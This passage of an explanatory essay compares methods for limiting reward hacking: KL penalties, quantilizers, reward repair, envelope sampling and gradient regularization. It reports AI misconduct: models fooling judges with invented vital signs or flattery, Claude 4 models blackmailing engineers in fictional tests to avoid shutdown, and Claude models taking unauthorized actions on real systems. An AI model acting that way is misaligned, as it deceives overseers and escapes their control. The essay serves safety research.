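T is the safety threshold, and u is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that situation. The bracket measures how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/m depends on how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and m is the highest of these averages.

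The factor 1/m appears because the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. In the simplest version of the proof, the outcomes fall at random into 1/m groups, and only one group is attainable. The agent chooses whichever outcome in that group has the highest proxy reward. The designers don't know which group will be attainable, so the proxy must give a safe outcome the highest reward in nearly every group, and each group requires its own information.

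If T = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) if m is one in a million, and at least half a gigabyte if m is one in a billion. Developers could provide either amount. The argument that the requirement is prohibitive depends on much larger estimates. For the coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

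The results also depend on how far people's preferences generalize. The basic theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is terrible doesn't help predict the reward of a nearly identical one. A second theorem groups similar outcomes into categories, where all outcomes in a category have the same true reward and the rewards of different categories are independent. The formula is the same, except that m is now the chance of reaching a category. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may still be tiny, because if one outcome in a category is unattainable, similar ones probably are too.

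That is plausible for narrow categories but less so for broad ones. If the categories were as broad as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt", a capable agent could almost always reach at least one of them, so m would be close to 1 and the minimum would fall to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer rule out that such a proxy was safe. This would not prove it safe, since someone would still have to define "hurt" in a way that a capable agent could not exploit. The argument therefore depends on whether a few broad distinctions capture most of what people care about, or whether there are many independent ways for an outcome to be bad.

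The proof also assumes that the designers' preferences are independent of what is attainable. But people develop their preferences in the world they live in. They tend to value things that exist in it, such as working power grids and other people, so an agent might learn a good deal about those preferences from the environment.

### Why a small amount of optimization helps

The result called Goldilocks' Law concerns a system that maximizes the proxy with a KL penalty for leaving the best uninformed policies. Let λ be the optimization pressure, which is 1/β in the earlier notation. When λ is small, the gain in true reward is about

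λ · (covariance of proxy and true reward under the base policy)

Any proxy with a positive correlation to the true reward will therefore help at first. In the toy traffic problem, the covariance is 0.155. With β = 5, λ is 0.2, so the formula gives a gain of 0.031, which matches the exact gain to three decimal places.

This reasoning applies only near the base policy. As λ grows, the system relies more on actions that the base policy seldom takes, and the covariance is a poor guide to how the proxy scores them. The theorem also requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out to be better than others, because otherwise the proxy would have nothing to select. It does not give the size of the improvement. If the proxy carries very little information, the gain might be tiny before the constraint has to stop the system.

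### Methods that fall outside the assumptions

The catastrophe theorem concerns an agent that fully maximizes its proxy, so it does not apply to quantilizers, KL penalties or early stopping. The coverage bound still limits these methods because it holds for any way of using a base policy and a reward model.

The catastrophe theorem also doesn't apply to objectives that judge actions instead of outcomes. Imitating people is the simplest example. MONA's approval reward is partly another, although an overseer's approval is also an imperfect guide. Marklund and colleagues note that outcome-based objectives are attractive because designers can reward a result, such as a cure for cancer, without knowing how to achieve it.

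All of these limits share a more basic assumption, that the system has to act on the information it already has. Systems that keep learning about the true reward avoid this assumption. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers could give feedback while they watch the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want from its surroundings. They present this approach as promising but do not prove that it prevents catastrophe.

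In the three-action example, an agent that can ask which hypothesis is true earns 10 under the first and 7 under the second, while the cautious agent earns 8 and 7. Asking therefore gains at most 2 points, so it is worthwhile only if the human time and delay involved are a smaller loss than that. The answer must also arrive before the agent acts, because an agent that takes A and then learns that hypothesis 2 was true has already lost 20.

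The limits also do not apply when the proxy is the true reward, as in Go. Only one reward is then plausible, so the best action under it is also the robust one.

The catastrophe theorem does not clearly apply to many deployed AI systems either. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then fix its parameters, so the model is not explicitly maximizing any reward when people use it. Some researchers worry that it might still behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions such a model is safe.

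## Improving the objective instead of restraining the optimizer

Designers who can correct the proxy reward may not need to restrain the system that optimizes it. In the toy traffic problem, the proxy reward is 4 for blocking the on-ramp and 3 for spacing the cars. If the designers lower the score for blocking to 2.9, a full maximizer spaces the cars every time and earns a true reward of 3, the highest possible. With the same corrected proxy, a system under a KL penalty with β = 1 earns only about 1.57, because the penalty keeps it close to ordinary driving.

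The correction involves no tradeoff for the maximizer. Lowering the score for blocking from 4 to 3.1 would leave its behaviour unchanged, and lowering it slightly further would solve the problem completely. This is the main argument that only methods that restrain the optimizer have explicit tradeoff curves. Outside a toy problem, the argument depends on how well designers can find a proxy's errors, and on whether the methods for finding them have settings and tradeoffs of their own.

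### Repairing a reward function with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates something designers often do by hand, which is to watch a system misbehave and then edit its reward. The designers supply a proxy and a reference policy. The method trains a new policy to maximize the proxy, pairs its runs with runs of the reference policy, and asks people which run in each pair is better. From the answers, a neural network learns a correction g for each move from a state s to a state s′ by an action a:

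repaired reward(s, a, s′) = proxy reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The method then trains another policy on the repaired reward and repeats the process.

When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the network could correct the ranking by raising the better run's score or lowering the worse run's score. The training objective favours lowering the worse run's score, because most known hacks exploit something the proxy overrates. The objective also discourages any correction to pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly.

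Comparing against a reference policy matters. In one test, a robot has to water all the tomatoes in a small grid, but the proxy also counts them as watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler. One rival method compared only the current policy's own runs with each other. Those runs all went to the sprinkler, so the method learned only about the tomatoes along the way. Another rival learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, that reward favored standing on a tomato square, and the robot stayed on one.

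The other tests were the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues used. Each round of the traffic experiment made 361 comparisons, pairing each of 19 runs of the new policy with each of 19 runs of the reference policy. The pandemic experiment made 6,241 comparisons per round. In all four environments, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference policy. The method also beat the best penalty for departing from the reference policy, even though the researchers tuned that penalty using the true reward. Most of the reference policies were weak, which puts any such penalty at a disadvantage.

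This method has no explicit setting like a quantilizer's q. The researchers measured the effort it requires by the number of comparisons, and in these tests safety and performance rose together. However, training length turned out to be a hidden setting. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than the repair process had, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the glucose simulation. The repaired proxy was accurate for the behaviour that people had compared, and longer training moved the policy beyond that behaviour. The researchers advise training for about as long as the repair process did, which is a form of early stopping.

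The guarantee that a repaired policy does at least as well as the reference policy also requires people to compare every possible pair of runs without error, judging each run by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The trained policy must also have stopped changing. The experiments instead used noisy, simulated judgments of total reward. The method worked about as well with a randomly initialized reference policy, but the theorem then guarantees only that the repaired policy does no worse than random behaviour.

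Another limitation is that the method discovers a hack by training a policy that performs it, running that policy and showing people the result. This is harmless in a simulator, but if the policy acts in the real world, a disastrous plan can do its damage on the first run, before people can repair the objective.

### Choosing which outputs to check

When expert judgment is expensive, designers also have to decide which outputs to send to the experts. Sampling from the base policy, the obvious choice, seldom finds the errors that training will exploit. In the toy traffic problem, eight samples of ordinary driving would include a blocked ramp only about 8 percent of the time.

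Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose a method called envelope sampling. The developers have a cheap judge, such as a language model with a written scoring guide, and can afford a small number of expert labels. They use the labels to correct the judge, then train against the corrected version with the usual KL penalty. If λ is the optimization pressure (1/β), the trained model's shortfall on the penalized objective, compared with a model trained on the experts' true reward, is at most

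(λ/2) · L · V

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the distribution from which the developers drew the labelled outputs. L is the largest likelihood ratio between any model that training might plausibly produce and that distribution.

A quantilizer limits such a ratio by restricting the policy, whereas envelope sampling limits it by labelling outputs the policy might produce. Suppose λ = 2 and V = 0.01. If some plausible model would make an output 1,000 times as common as it is in the labelled sample, the bound is 10, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. If the ratio is at most 5, the bound is 0.05.

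The distribution with the smallest worst-case ratio is the envelope. It weights each output by the highest probability that any plausible optimized model gives it, then rescales the weights so they sum to one. To sample from it, developers first train a model against the uncorrected judge, which may well teach it to hack the judge. They then draw outputs from that model and keep the rarer ones more often.

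The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for physicians. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring guide after seeing eight labelled notes, drawn either from the base policy or from the envelope.

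| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling base-policy notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Since 1.6 percent of the base policy's notes had this fault, a set of eight would include a faulty note only about 12 percent of the time. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, and the completeness score still rose. But overall quality improved by just 0.007 over the untrained model, so the result is better evidence that the method avoided a hack than that it optimized usefully.

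A second experiment isolated the effect of choosing the labels. A model answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 percent to 37.7 percent. The error rate was still above 33 percent with 256 labels from the base policy, but only 2.1 percent with the same number from the envelope.

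Envelope sampling's settings specify how far the judge might be from the truth, and don't directly trade performance for safety. Assuming a larger error covers worse judges, but it spreads the labels over more outputs and weakens the bound. The theorem requires both the true reward and the corrected judge to lie within the assumed distance of the original judge, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this. Designers of quantilizers have a similar problem, because they must guess how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour causes.

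### Steering training toward accurate regions

Gradient regularization is meant to keep training in places where the proxy is already right, without correcting the proxy itself. It assumes that many hacks are narrow peaks in the proxy. For example, a judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with a peculiar arrangement of brackets and low marks to almost the same answer without them. If similar answers have similar true rewards, a sharp peak in the proxy has to be an error.

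Training therefore maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ · ‖gradient of expected proxy reward‖²

The gradient measures how quickly the expected proxy reward changes as the model's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Near a narrow peak, small changes to the parameters change the expected reward a lot, so the penalty favours broad, flat regions. The penalty doesn't depend on how far the model has moved from its base policy.

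Ackermann and colleagues compared this with a KL penalty on Qwen models, tuning the strength of each. In the chat task, the proxy came from a reward model, and another language model judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. In the mathematics task, the proxy was either a fixed rule or a small language model acting as judge.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
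|---|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat win rate, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics accuracy with a rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics accuracy with a rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics accuracy with a judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics accuracy with a judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

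In the last row, the model trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge and got nearly every problem wrong. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage, and gradient regularization prevented more. With the fixed rule, the KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points, while gradient regularization raised it by 4. Models trained with gradient regularization followed the required answer format slightly less well. The method added little computation. It lengthened the update after each batch of answers from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the batch took 7.4 seconds.

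Periodically replacing the reference model in a KL penalty weakens the limit on rare events. Yet on a summarization task, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62 to 78 percent. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient shrank late in each period while the reward model's predictions became more accurate. Simply weakening the KL penalty did not have the same effect. The resets therefore weakened the safety guarantee but improved behaviour as measured by the stronger reward model that served as the true reward.

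γ is a setting, and a large enough value would presumably stop useful learning, as a heavy KL penalty does. But at moderate values the method improved on both alternatives, so these experiments show no loss of performance to plot against a gain in safety. They also offer no safety guarantee. The supporting theorems assume that actions vary continuously and that true reward changes gradually between similar actions, which may not be so for a mathematics answer that one wrong digit can ruin. And some errors are broad. If a judge overrates flattery however the model words it, flattery is a flat region, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could then steer a model toward the hack. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

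### Teaching a model why some actions are better

Developers can also try to change a model's values so that it is not inclined to exploit a flawed reward or harm people to complete a task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic approached this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

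Researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of staged dilemma, which gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it further on different sets of examples.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
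| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice conversations resembled it much less, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no action to take, yet they worked as well with a small fraction of the text. Their quality was critical. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate was 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

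The advice conversations also gave the best results on a broader automated audit. Training on the staged dilemmas lowered the score on the dilemmas but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

The method has no setting that trades performance for safety. More and better text reduced misbehaviour, and the main resources required were the text and the computation. The paper's main text reports no figures for lost capability, so it doesn't establish that misbehaviour fell without any loss of capability.

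Anthropic measured capability directly in another project, published in August 2026. It had Claude search for ways to fix ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, such as deception and sycophancy. Claude found a fix for each one, closing between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score without any loss on the capabilities tested. In a larger test, Claude Sonnet 5 used just over 2,000 training examples to close 65 percent of the gap in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

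These results are impressive, but they show no capability loss partly because the project rejected any method that hurt general capabilities by its own measure. It searched for the safest method with no measured loss and did not examine how much more safety a small loss would allow. Anthropic also notes that the accepted methods may have damaged capabilities nobody tested.

### Whether the lesson carries over

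A trained disposition is valuable only if the model keeps it in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues found that a disposition trained in advice conversations can carry over to staged dilemmas, and that the effect survived further reinforcement learning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a less optimistic general assessment on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

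The two accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* reports the methods that generalized best in a search through many that did not, and its first attempt is an example of narrow learning. We lack a way to tell in advance which kind of result a method will produce. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand, so inspecting the alignment training data alone would not reveal the difference.

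The problem arose in practice in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Kutasov and colleagues had already cautioned that their methods would probably not stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training tasks encouraged it.

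A quantilizer has a known cap on how common any action can become, but nobody can state a comparable number for a model's values. The model's developers can report a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent on a test, but they cannot say how that rate will change in situations unlike the test.

### The same dispute in image classification

Researchers have argued for years about whether making image classifiers more robust necessarily makes them less accurate, and they have the advantage that they can measure both. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing every pixel so slightly that people hardly notice. Adversarial training defends against this by training the classifier on the most damaging small changes. The designer explicitly sets the maximum size of these changes, but the method keeps no base policy.

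The early results looked like a simple tradeoff. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 95 to 87 percent and raised accuracy under attack from almost nothing to about 46 percent.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a conflict can be built into the task. In their model, the correct label y is either 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95. Many weak features are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean with the same sign as y. With 10,000 weak features and means of 0.03 · y, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who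 can shift each feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of every mean, making the classifier wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

No clever design escapes this. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the strong feature is correct with probability p, then

accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

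| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

This explicit tradeoff curve arises without anyone restraining an optimizer, because the most accurate prediction depends on information that an attacker can corrupt.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image datasets are not like this. They found that any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack can change each value by at most about 0.03. The attacked versions of a cat image therefore never overlap with those of a dog image, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Yang and colleagues attributed the observed conflict to training methods that do not make classifiers smooth enough or do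 not generalize well.

An existence proof does not show how to find the classifier, and progress since then has been substantial but incomplete. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used larger models and large amounts of synthetic data to reach about 94 percent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 74 percent under attack. Both figures are well above those of 2017, so the curve from that time reflected the methods available rather than a law. Ordinary classifiers are still more accurate on unaltered images, and the researchers predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent. They estimated that people would do no better, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

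The debate has moved from whether the two goals conflict in principle to how much data and computation it takes to reduce the conflict. For alignment, this suggests that tradeoff curves are not unique to restrained optimizers and that no measured curve should be treated as permanent.

### What a better objective does to the curve

Methods that improve the objective can beat restraint on both measures at once, and often do, because they remove some of the errors in the proxy rather than only limiting the damage from them. The lower bounds for imperfect objectives hold for a fixed amount of information about the true reward, and new comparisons or expert labels add to that information.

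Some error always remains, though, and the designers then have to decide how hard to optimize the improved proxy. The worked example for quantilizers shows how the two approaches combine. There, k is the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, and the guaranteed total is 100 − 50q − k/q. Suppose a repair reduces k:

| Hidden cost k | Best q | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 85.9 |
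| 0.1 | 0.045 | 95.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 98.6 |

Each repair raises the whole curve and lets the designers optimize harder, but the curve disappears only when k reaches zero. The glucose result is consistent with this, since the repaired reward was good enough for limited but not unlimited optimization. Envelope sampling keeps its KL penalty for the same reason.

One could therefore say that restraint makes the tradeoff between safety and performance explicit, but imperfect information causes it. The strongest evidence against a general tradeoff is that several of these methods had no measured loss of performance. But the lack of a measured loss is weak evidence of safety if the tests cover only known failures, and some of the burden has shifted to steps that a plot of performance would leave out. People must supply comparisons, experts must label outputs, and in two of the methods someone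 must first train a model that may hack.

The larger worry is that designers may trust a repair too much. In the example, suppose they believe they have cut k to 0.01 and choose q = 0.014 accordingly, but the repair missed a rare exploit and k is still 1. The guaranteed total is then about 29, far below the 85.9 they could have had by leaving the proxy alone and choosing q for k = 1.
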